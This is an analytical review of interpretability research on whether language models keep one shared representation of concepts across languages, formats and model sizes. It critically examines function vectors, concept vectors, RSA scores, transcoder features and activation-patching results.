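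Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, using either one vocabulary for both languages or a separate one for each. The two kinds of model had nearly the same error, and both were worse at English than a model trained on English alone. Howe and Wingate conclude that small models keep the two languages almost entirely apart early in training. The comparison is at most weak evidence for this, because English and Chinese have few tokens in common anyway, so separating their vocabularies removes little that a model could have used. The larger models were also further from fully trained, and the deficit in English was still shrinking when the runs ended.

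Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the score for sharing facts from 0.9% to 12.6%, compared with only 3.0% for a shuffled dictionary. So the separate symbols are part of the problem between real languages, but most of the gap remained. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) found that even when two languages used the same tokens, evidence for a grammatical rule in one helped models learn the other only slightly.

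Languages that share few facts can still affect each other's representations. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second training language to 310-million-parameter models shifted their representations of English concepts more than those representations usually vary between English-only runs. This looks more like entanglement between the languages than a single shared representation, although each bilingual model was trained only once.

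Howe and Wingate's last experiment stays within English. They invented 15,000 people and described each in two formats, a short biography and a set of questions with answers. Models with 35 million parameters then trained on these texts for many passes. When asked to continue a biography, they recalled the right fact at these rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
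|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, one vocabulary | 18.8% |

The model with a single vocabulary recalled facts in biographies much worse than the model with two, although it had the best chance of storing each fact once. It answered nearly every question correctly in the other format, so if it had been using one stored copy of each fact for both formats, its recall in biographies should have been nearly perfect too.

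Howe and Wingate's explanation is that the two formats compete for the same limited capacity. A question specifies exactly which fact is needed, while a half-finished biography could continue in several ways, so questions give a clearer signal and take most of the capacity. Separate vocabularies protect some of the parts of the model that handle biographies from that competition. They may also help simply because a second set of embeddings adds parameters for storing facts. Either way, when capacity was short, one format crowded out the other instead of merging with it. This is some evidence against the idea that limited capacity leads to sharing, and it suggests that a model responds differently to many equal codes than to two formats of unequal difficulty.

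### An early fork

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when in training a model settles on a shared solution or separate ones. They trained dozens of small transformers, most with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The two "languages" used different sentence templates but spelled names, cities and years the same way. All the models learned to recall facts in the language they had read them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

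To follow the representations, the researchers compared the activations for a fact in two languages, X and Y:

unification = average of [ similarity(X, Y) / similarity(X, X) ].

The denominator measures how similar different wordings of the fact are within one language. The score correlated at 0.97 with recall across languages, and early in training it already distinguished models that would transfer well from those that would not. The models that ended up transferring poorly went through a phase in which they grouped sentences more by language than by meaning.

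This phase was more likely when the language predicted the answer less well and when the languages were harder to tell apart. Language can predict the answer because, for example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. When Blum and colleagues added facts that evened out how often each answer appeared in each language, transfer improved without any fact appearing in both languages. Making the languages easier to tell apart had the opposite effect. In models that read one letter at a time, writing the second language's templates in capitals made transfer worse, although the content was identical.

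By this account, cloned vocabularies are close to the hardest case for learning a shared solution. Every token shows which code it belongs to, and this always helps predict the next token, which must come from the same code. A model should therefore learn to distinguish the codes first.

Adding more sentence templates improved transfer in Blum and colleagues' models, because it made it harder to tell which templates belonged to which language. Training ten times as long didn't improve transfer, and neither did using ten times as many facts.

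## Do concepts keep one representation across question formats, prose, mathematics and code?

Large language models process the same concept in many natural formats. The relation between "hot" and "cold" can appear in a list of examples, a quiz with four options, a French exercise or a line of code. Although researchers can't choose a finished model's training data, as they could with invented codes, they can look for components that respond to a concept whatever its format and check whether those components produce the answers.

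### Function vectors and concept vectors

Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never names the relation. Todd and colleagues (2024) found that a small set of attention heads carries much of the information about the relation. The sum of those heads' outputs is called a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's activations while it processes the bare prompt "fast:" can make it answer "slow".

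In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues tested whether function vectors depend on format. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. They tested the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

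The researchers used activation patching to choose the heads for the function vectors. They ranked the heads by how much inserting their average output on normal prompts into prompts with scrambled examples raised the probability of the right answer, then added up the outputs of the top few. For the concept vectors, they ignored the answers and ranked the heads by their RSA scores for concept.

No model had a single head in common between the top five of the two rankings. Longer lists overlap a little:

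| Model | Attention heads | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The last column is 100² divided by the number of heads. Both kinds of head occur at similar depths, and a head that ranks high on one list is more likely than most to rank high on the other, but the heads at the top of the two lists are mostly different. The lower parts of the causal ranking mean little because most heads had almost no measurable effect.

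### What happens to "salty"

To see what each vector does, the researchers used prompts that mix two tasks. Some examples give antonyms and others translate English words into French. The last word is "salty", with no answer. Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the model's activations. These were the largest changes in probability, in percentage points:

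| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and the bracket begins an answer such as "(d)", so the function vector evidently encoded the format of its source prompts as well as the relation. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely in all three cases. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so they don't simply encode "English antonym".

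"Salty" is a favourable example, because the researchers had tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across all the relations, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more often kept their effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors also did better when the researchers measured how consistent the model's predictions were after adding vectors from different formats. That measure favours weak vectors, because any two vectors that barely change the predictions will give nearly the same results.

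Concept vectors also depend on the prompt, because they can strengthen a task it already suggests but rarely get the model to perform one without that cue. In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 experiments, adding a concept vector to a prompt with no examples produced the right answer only 14% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in the 70B version, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors.

### Nearly at right angles, but still interchangeable

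For the same relation, function vectors from open questions are nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions, but the two could still contain a shared, format-independent concept that a linear method could find. Opiełka and colleagues go too far when they take the angle as evidence against this. Suppose the vector for one format is (1, 10, 0) and for the other (1, 0, 10). Their cosine is about 0.01, but their first components are the same, so a later layer that uses only that component would get the same input from both.

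The researchers' own patching results suggest that something like this happens. In Llama 3.1 70B, copying the output of the best head from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open questions in English raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. Copying it from open questions in French raised the probability by 41 points. Copying from open questions to multiple choice raised it by at most 2 points, perhaps because the model still has to find the matching letter after identifying the relation. None of the top concept-vector heads ranked among the five most effective heads for any pair of formats.

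Other evidence suggests that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors slightly differently, by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts without examples from those on prompts with examples. He tested twelve tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vectors reached 74% accuracy whether or not the template matched. For translation into Spanish, accuracy fell from 83% when the template matched to 66% when it didn't. After accounting for the task, the cosine between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred.

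Nadaf's results don't show that function vectors are invariant to every format. All of his templates contained a word that named the task, and none was multiple choice. He also reported the best accuracy over many layers and strengths, which makes any vector look more effective.

### Shared heads that do affect the answer

The separation between invariant heads and causal heads may partly reflect how researchers look for them. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one head gives "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals that never uses the word "city". On average, 73% of the heads found for a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction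 or examples.

The researchers then copied the heads' average activity into prompts that gave only a word like "Japan", with no indication of the task. Activity from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. So at least some components keep their meaning across two kinds of prompt and help produce the answer.

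The criterion for these heads was loose: a head qualified if, on at least 10% of the prompts, one of the ten words that best matched its output came from a prepared list. The 73% figure also comes from prompts that the model answered correctly. The patching results are better evidence, but they cover instructions and examples, not multiple choice, where Opiełka and his co-authors' function vectors differed most. The two findings can therefore both hold, for different formats.

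Yang and colleagues also suggest why wording can affect accuracy even when a representation is shared. Accuracy on the same antonyms differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that failed tended to activate the shared heads more weakly, and strengthening that activation corrected some failures. A model that can do a task in one wording but not another may therefore have a single representation that the second wording activates too weakly, rather than two separate ones.

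### Do larger models depend less on format?

In the table of attention heads, the list of 100 invariant heads and the list of 100 causal heads have fewer heads in common in larger models. The overlap falls from 28 heads to 6 in Llama and from 39 to 13 in Qwen. But larger models have more heads, so two lists of 100 are less likely to overlap by chance. The overlap is about three times the chance level in both Llama models, and rises from three times to nearly seven times in Qwen. These figures don't show that the invariant and causal heads become more distinct in larger models, or that they become the same heads.

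The steering experiments also do little to support the consolidation hypothesis. Function vectors taken from French prompts made the two larger models noticeably more likely to answer in French, but had a negligible effect in the smaller ones. Vectors from Spanish prompts had almost the same effect on French answers, so they seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language". On this measure, the larger models' function vectors carried more information about the format, though this could also be because the larger models responded more strongly to any vector.

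Larger models also have more heads to search. The best of 5,120 heads will tend to have a higher RSA score than the best of 1,024, even if heads in both models are equally good on average. Researchers comparing model sizes would have to choose the heads on one set of prompts and score them on another.

### "Previous" and "next"

In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found no invariant representation of "previous" or "next" in the two Llama models. Some prompts used familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday or seven → eight. Others showed a row of letters or words with a star in it and asked for the item just before or after the star. The highest RSA score for any head was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal concepts (antonym, category and translation). The heads' activity grouped these prompts by the kind of list or by whether they contained words or letters.

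The 70-billion-parameter model still answered 98% of the familiar list problems and 62% of the star problems correctly. It probably used different methods for them, because recalling that Tuesday follows Monday requires knowledge of the week, while finding the letter after a star requires only the prompt. This difference makes the test harder than the antonym test, where the relation and most of the steps needed to answer stay the same across formats.

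Llama 3.1 70B also did badly when it had to apply "next" to an unfamiliar order. In each puzzle, it saw an example such as "abc" becoming "abd" and had to change another string, such as "ghi", in the same way. It solved 7 of 20 puzzles with the normal alphabet, 2 of 20 with a slightly rearranged one and none of 20 with a heavily rearranged one. These failures are consistent with the model lacking a general concept of "next", but a base model given only one example may also have failed to infer the rule. The researchers looked only for linear representations, so the model might encode "next" in another way.

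### Eighteen concepts in six forms

Yuan and Su tested a wider range of formats with a set of prompts called the TriForm benchmark. It covers 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space, such as the greatest common divisor, modus ponens, set intersection and mental rotation. Each concept has three problems, and each problem appears in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. For modus ponens, the English version is an inference that the ground is wet because it rains. The mathematical version is P → Q, P ⊢ Q, and the Python version is a short function that returns q if p holds.

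The table gives each model's highest RSA scores for concept and form, and the accuracy of probes trained on one form and tested on another, where guessing would score 5.6%. The last two columns come from patching. Yuan and Su copied the activations at the end of an English prompt into the same problem in another form, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. These counts are averaged over layers.

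| Model | Concept RSA | Form RSA | Probe accuracy | English into mathematics | English into Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% | 71% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% | 68% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% | 65% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% | 68% | 16% |

Surface form is the main influence on the activations in every model, even after adjusting for the different maximum scores. The concept has a smaller effect, which is usually strongest in the middle layers.

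Yuan and Su infer from the patching scores that models separate statements of an argument, whether in prose or notation, from procedures such as code. Their scores for Chinese don't fit this explanation well. Chinese prose states an argument just as English prose does, yet copying English activations into Chinese preserved only 27 to 50% of the likely tokens. In every model, this was less than copying them into mathematics preserved. The prompts also already contain their conclusions, so the measure compares the model's predictions of what text follows a finished argument. These can depend on the language and punctuation at the end as much as on the reasoning.

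### The ten-dimensional subspace

Yuan and Su next tried to separate the concept from the form. For each concept, they averaged the activations over all 18 prompts. Each average includes the six forms equally, so most of the effect of form cancels out. They then used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which the 18 averages differ most. Along those directions, the concept RSA rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39, while the form RSA fell to 0.12 in GPT-2 XL and below 0.06 in the other models.

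The improvement looks larger than it is because the test reuses the prompts that determined the directions. Each prompt makes up an eighteenth of the average for its own concept. With 1,600 or more activations, this overlap is enough for the method to sort random noise into 18 arbitrary groups. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A better test is to find the directions using some of the concepts and apply them to the rest. Yuan and Su did this with three, six or nine concepts held out, and the RSA scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. These are about as high as the original scores, but the maximum is higher with fewer concepts, at about 0.81 for three and 0.53 for nine. As a share of the maximum, Mistral 7B's score drops from 95% to between 52% and 62%. The directions therefore capture something that applies to new concepts, but much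 less well than the first result suggests.

The method could never have found a large subspace, because 18 averages can differ along at most 17 directions. The result of ten directions therefore doesn't mean much by itself, and a benchmark with 500 concepts might need many more.

Copying only these ten directions between forms preserved 90 to 96% of the likely tokens, slightly less than copying random directions did. Deleting directions is more informative. Yuan and Su measured how much this changed the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Deleting the ten concept directions gave values of 0.05 to 0.43, while deleting five directions that distinguish the forms gave 0.70 to 2.02. Deleting the form directions had 1.6 times the effect of deleting the concept directions in GPT-2 XL, and about 14 to 21 times the effect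 in the other models. The paper's error estimates also need checking, because all five 95% confidence intervals for the patching scores lie entirely below the scores themselves.

### Does the shared part grow with scale?

Yuan and Su conclude that the concept signal strengthens with scale, because the concept RSA doubles from 0.100 in GPT-2 XL to 0.200 in Mistral 7B. However, the larger Llama 3.1 8B reaches only 0.165. The form RSA also rises by 0.10 from GPT-2 XL to Mistral, so the concept RSA grows faster only in relative terms.

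The smallest model, GPT-2 XL, is also the oldest. OpenAI released it in 2019 after training it mostly on English web pages, so its lower scores on a test with Chinese, French and Python could easily come from its training data instead of its size. This applies especially to the jump in probe accuracy from 33% to 53% between GPT-2 XL and Qwen 2.5 3B, which Yuan and Su describe as a possible qualitative shift between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters.

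The two Qwen models are the only pair from the same family. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, the concept RSA rises from 0.126 to 0.150 and probe accuracy from 53% to 60%. These increases are consistent with consolidation, but they are small and come from a single pair of models.

The patching scores do not rise with model size. GPT-2 XL has the highest or second-highest score for all four pairs of forms that Yuan and Su tested, and Llama 3.1 8B scores lower than GPT-2 XL on all four. Between the two Qwen models, two scores go up slightly and two go down. If larger models used more compatible representations across formats, activations from one form should work better when patched into another. Deleting the shared directions also had much less effect in the 7 and 8 billion parameter models than in GPT-2 XL. The concept may be easier to find in larger models without having more influence on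 their predictions.

No one seems to have published a replication of the TriForm tests on models above 8 billion parameters. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) used six sizes of Qwen 2.5 that would suit one, in a study of models with up to 32 billion parameters, though it aimed to compare models with one another. Running the TriForm prompts on the same six would allow a comparison across sizes without most of the differences between model families.

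### The same numbers in every form

The names and numbers that recur across the six forms of a problem could inflate these scores. Yuan and Su's printed example for modus ponens also labels the rule, with a Python function called "modus_ponens" and the line "Rule: MP" in the structured version. A model could group some prompts by these labels, or by the letters P and Q, without representing the inference.

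The probes are especially vulnerable because they are trained on English prompts and tested on the same 54 problems in Python, so they could succeed just by recognising a problem. Training them on two of the three problems for each concept and testing them on the third, in another form, would prevent this.

The RSA scores have a similar but more limited weakness. Each prompt shares its concept with 17 others, of which five are the same problem in a different form, two are different problems in the same form, and ten differ in both. Calculating the score with only those ten as matches would show how much of the concept signal remains when both the problem and the form change. Shared numbers probably don't account for all of the signal, but without this calculation we can't tell how much of it they explain.

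Other researchers already use similar controls for patching. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies activations from prompts that follow the same rule but use different tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copies activations from a different question, because those from the same question might carry its numbers and names.

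Yuan and Su's TriForm design puts every concept in every form, so the effects of concept and form can be separated. This is an advantage over the common design in which each category comes from a different dataset. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B that distinguished three types of reasoning perfectly. Each type came from a different benchmark, so the probes might only have recognised the benchmarks. When the researchers removed everything that the benchmark labels could predict, accuracy fell to chance. But this would also have removed any real difference between the types of reasoning, because the two sets of labels were the same.

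### When the invariant representation is not the one in charge

Some small representations control a model's answers across different wordings. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, asked Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B whether short arguments were valid, using 14 families of wording. They searched for the fewest directions in a layer's activity that preserved the answers when they replaced the rest of that activity with its average. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one at layer 21 of Gemma. The same directions also worked for arguments with nonsense words and for wordings left out of the search. Deleting them reduced accuracy on the arguments to about chance, but left factual knowledge, multiplication and ordinary text prediction mostly intact.

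This is a stronger causal test than Yuan and Su's, because it measures answers to a task. It may still capture only the end of the reasoning, since a single direction can represent the verdict "valid" or "invalid" once the model has reached it. Probes could read the verdict almost perfectly at about the same depth, and earlier layers generally needed more directions. The model could have processed different wordings through separate mechanisms before it represented the verdict along the same direction. All the wordings were also in English.

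Opiełka et al., by contrast, found that the most invariant heads, the concept-vector heads, have little effect on the answer. They suggest that these heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which produce an answer in the required format, or that they might be a backup that normally does nothing. The researchers did not test this, but one could disable the concept-vector heads and check whether the function-vector heads stop carrying the relation. If they do, the first explanation is right. If nothing changes until the function-vector heads are disabled as well, the second is more likely.

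They also patched one head at a time. If twenty invariant heads do the same job, restoring one may have almost no effect even though the group matters. The small individual effects are therefore weaker evidence against a causal role than they appear. The case against a causal role is also weakened because the combined concept vectors can steer the model when the prompt already contains the relation.

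As a model grows, it could develop better format-invariant representations while still answering through mechanisms tied to each format. Its RSA scores would rise, but getting better at open questions might not make it better at multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues found in 2025 that concept vectors could encode the right relation even when the model gave the wrong answer. Showing that the mechanisms also merge would require evidence that the invariant components influence answers more in larger models than in smaller ones, and neither the steering results nor Yuan and Su's deletions show that.

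## Do languages share more concepts in larger models?

Models can learn two invented codes almost entirely separately, but they seem to share much more between real languages. The best-known evidence that this sharing grows with model size comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, correctly completes a sentence that begins 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese.

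They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Both use a dictionary of features, but the transcoder reproduces what the network's layers compute, so researchers can estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the most influential features.

The three graphs had the same overall structure. Features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs, so features that were active in every language did not always have the same influence in each.

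The researchers then swapped features between prompts. When they replaced the oppositeness features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the smallness features with heat features produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These results are good evidence of a shared mechanism. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, so those features may be only part of what the model normally uses.

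### Does the larger model share twice as much?

To measure sharing more generally, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each layer, they calculated how much the active features overlapped between two language versions of the same paragraph, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Sharing was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

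Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article that accompanied the research, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The text of the paper describes the increase without giving this number. Neither publication names the smaller model or says how the two models' training data compare, so the result could come from more parameters, more data, longer training or all three.

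The overlap can also double without the number of shared features doubling. Suppose each version of a paragraph activates 100 features. If the two versions share 25, then 175 are active in at least one of them, and the overlap is 25/175, or 0.14. If they share 44, the overlap is 44/156, or 0.28, which is twice as high with only about three-quarters more shared features. On the other hand, if Haiku had the larger dictionary, feature splitting would have lowered its score, and the true difference could be larger than reported.

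Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal report, found that the overlap also rises with the length of the text. This might only mean that irrelevant features accumulate in longer texts. To check, the researchers measured the overlap between English and French paragraphs at the first sentence and at the last. It was higher at the last sentence if the paragraphs were translations of each other, but lower if they were unrelated. Irrelevant features should not have opposite effects in the two cases, so the researchers think the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if they read texts of the same length.

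### Models of different sizes with the same training data

BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models from 2022, allows a cleaner comparison because its models share the same training text and vocabulary. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) studied versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. For each language, they found the 50 neurons in a layer that carried the most information about a grammatical property, such as number or gender. They then counted how many of these neurons each pair of languages shared.

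The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, contrary to what the consolidation hypothesis predicts. Overlap rose steadily only in the largest model, which has just four usable checkpoints. In each of the other two models, overlap fell almost to zero at one checkpoint. The models also did badly in English at those checkpoints, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the saved files may be faulty.

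Part of the smallest model's lead could be due to chance. Its layers have 1,024 neurons, so two random sets of 50 would share 4.9% of their neurons on average. The largest model's layers have 2,048 neurons, which halves this to 2.4%. In the finished small model, the average overlap for grammatical case was 7%, not far above chance. A fair comparison would subtract the overlap expected by chance from each model's result.

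Yuan and Su also compared languages when they tested reasoning concepts in different forms. The table shows the highest CKA score for any layer, averaged over pairs of English, French and Chinese. The last column gives each model's score for patching from English into Chinese.

| Model | CKA between languages | Tokens preserved, English into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 0.751 | 50% |
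| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.812 | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.844 | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.867 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 | 27% |

GPT-2 XL has the lowest CKA but the highest patching score. Both scores are slightly higher in the larger of the two Qwen models, which are the only pair from the same family. But with only 54 problems in each language, CKA is very prone to inflation in wider models, so its rise of 0.03 is weak evidence that the larger model shares more concepts across languages.

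CKA can also rise when languages are represented separately. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared separate models, each trained on one of nine languages. The CKA between them rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while scores for mismatched sentences stayed near zero. The models share no neurons, so their similarity must come from similarities between the languages. Two separate representations inside one multilingual model could become more alike for the same reason.

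Larger models do transfer more knowledge between languages, as *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found in every model family it tested, though the gains diminished with size.

### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas and co-authors developed a version of activation patching for translation prompts. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applies it to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. Suppose the model is about to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers take the model's activations for the word "mill" from other translation prompts, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and average them. From a middle layer onwards, they replace the activations for "skirt" with this average. If the model answers "moulin", the French word for "mill", the inserted activations carried the concept without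 carrying Spanish or Polish.

Körner and colleagues did this with 256 pairs of nouns. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted word at least as accurately as in normal translation. It sometimes did better because averaging over languages removes ambiguity. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, but few other languages use one word for both. Patching changed the answer from "avocado" to "attorney", the expected translation, but this doesn't show that the model had become better at translating.

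Grammar also seems to be partly shared. Brinkmann and co-authors found common feature directions for grammatical concepts in different languages, according to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025).

These findings fit the semantic hub hypothesis of Wu and co-authors, which proposes that a model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning close together in a shared space, whatever their language or type. Under this hypothesis, the early layers translate each input into that space, and the late layers translate the result into the output language. The hypothesis allows a model to have one representation of "mill" and still need separate machinery to read and write the word in each language.

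### Is the shared space English?

Wendler and co-authors found in 2024 that Llama 2 often seemed to arrive at an English word before producing its equivalent in another language. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which word they would produce. Schut and co-authors also found that models favour English-like representations. One interpretation is that a model translates its input into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

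However, the logit lens can show English even when the concept's representation is neutral. The lens gives each word the score

score = h · u,

where h is the activation and u is the word's list of output weights. Suppose the first component stands for largeness and the second for French. The output weights might be (1, 0) for "large" and (0.6, 0.8) for "grand". A middle-layer activation of (1, 0) contains nothing about language, but it gives "large" a score of 1 and "grand" only 0.6. If a later layer adds the French component, the activation becomes (1, 1), and "grand" wins by 1.4 to 1.

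In the graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for largeness that the languages share had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional features for their own language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output. This would explain most of Wendler and co-authors' results without assuming that models translate into English internally.

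If the shared space were really English, English activations should also be the best ones to insert. Körner and colleagues tested this with activations from a prompt that copies an English word. When the output was Chinese or Russian, these activations did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes did worse. However, the comparison favours the average, because combining dozens of language pairs reduces noise. A single non-English pair would have been a fairer comparison. English activations generally did better in OLMo-2 7B, whose training text was meant to be entirely English, so how far the space leans towards English probably depends on the training data.

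Harrasse and colleagues varied the training data directly. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another on the other four languages alone. For each transcoder feature, they calculated

multilingual score = −Σ p log p / log 5,

where p is each language's share of the texts that activate the feature. The score is 0 for a feature that responds to one language, 0.43 for one that responds equally to two and 1 for one that responds equally to all five. In every mixture, the average rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, so a shared middle doesn't depend on English.

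This score measures invariance but not selectivity, so a feature that responded to every comma would score 1. Harrasse and colleagues partly address this by drawing graphs for individual sentences, in which the middle layers also contained groups of multilingual features. They call the shared space an architectural property, but it was missing from their 4-layer models, where every layer had about the same score. Those models were also smaller and learned from translated children's stories, so it isn't clear that having fewer layers caused this.

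Adding a second training language shifts a model's English concepts, and *Double Trouble* found that these shifts persist even after researchers explicitly align the models' representations. Different second languages can shift the same concept in opposite directions. A shared space is therefore not necessarily neutral between its languages.

### What do translations of a sentence have in common?

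DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, is by far the largest model in these studies whose size is public. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied it in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, using about 2,000 short English sentences, each with an English paraphrase and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Italian, Turkish, German and Arabic. They averaged the activations for each sentence's six translations. Wording and grammar vary between languages, so averaging should partly cancel them out and leave mostly the meaning.

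If X is the activation for the English sentence and T is the average of its translations, the researchers removed the shared part with

X − (X · T / |T|²) T.

This subtracts however much of X points along T. If X is (3, 4) and T is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

They then tested whether they could still match the English sentence to its paraphrase. Before the subtraction, the right paraphrase was among the three most similar sentences 85% of the time. Removing the average of the sentence's own translations reduced this to 66%, while removing the average for an unrelated sentence reduced it only to 83%. So the translations share something specific to the sentence's meaning, and the English sentence contains it too. The subtraction had a negligible effect on grammar. A probe identified the sentence's sequence of word types, such as pronoun, verb and noun, 85% of the time both before and after.

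Still, most paraphrases remained easy to find. English paraphrases often share words, such as "must" and "rules" in "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", and those words could be enough to match them. The 66% is also from the layer that did best after the subtraction, so other layers may have lost more. An average can also miss parts of the meaning that a model encodes in a more complicated way.

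Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the activations for unrelated sentences with the same sequence of word types, to capture grammar. This average and the one for meaning shared across languages together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, but they did not test systematically whether the shared part grows with size. They also did not test whether inserting the averages into the model would change its output.

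### When does sharing begin?

Checkpoints from BLOOM suggest that the model first represents concepts separately for each language and later shares representations across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for neurons that respond to concepts such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they ranked the model's neurons separately for each language by how well their activity distinguished sentences that contain the concept from sentences that don't.

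In the 560-million-parameter model, the rankings of neurons for each concept became more alike across languages during training. By the end, two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept. The model has roughly 100,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about half a percent. The sharing developed mainly in the middle layers. Noise in the rankings may explain some of the remaining difference between languages, and comparing rankings from two sets of English sentences would show how much.

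The researchers also set the top 500 Spanish neurons for a concept to their typical values and let the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps, it wrote about the right concept, mostly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about the concept but mostly in English, so the neurons had evidently lost much of their connection to Spanish. Consolidation predicts this sequence, which is the reverse of what happened in the deep linear networks.

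Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity forces the model to merge its representations. But they found the same trends in a version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, nearly thirteen times as many as the smaller model. If limited capacity were the main cause, one might expect the larger model to merge less. It may still have had too little capacity, though, because it was trained on 46 languages.

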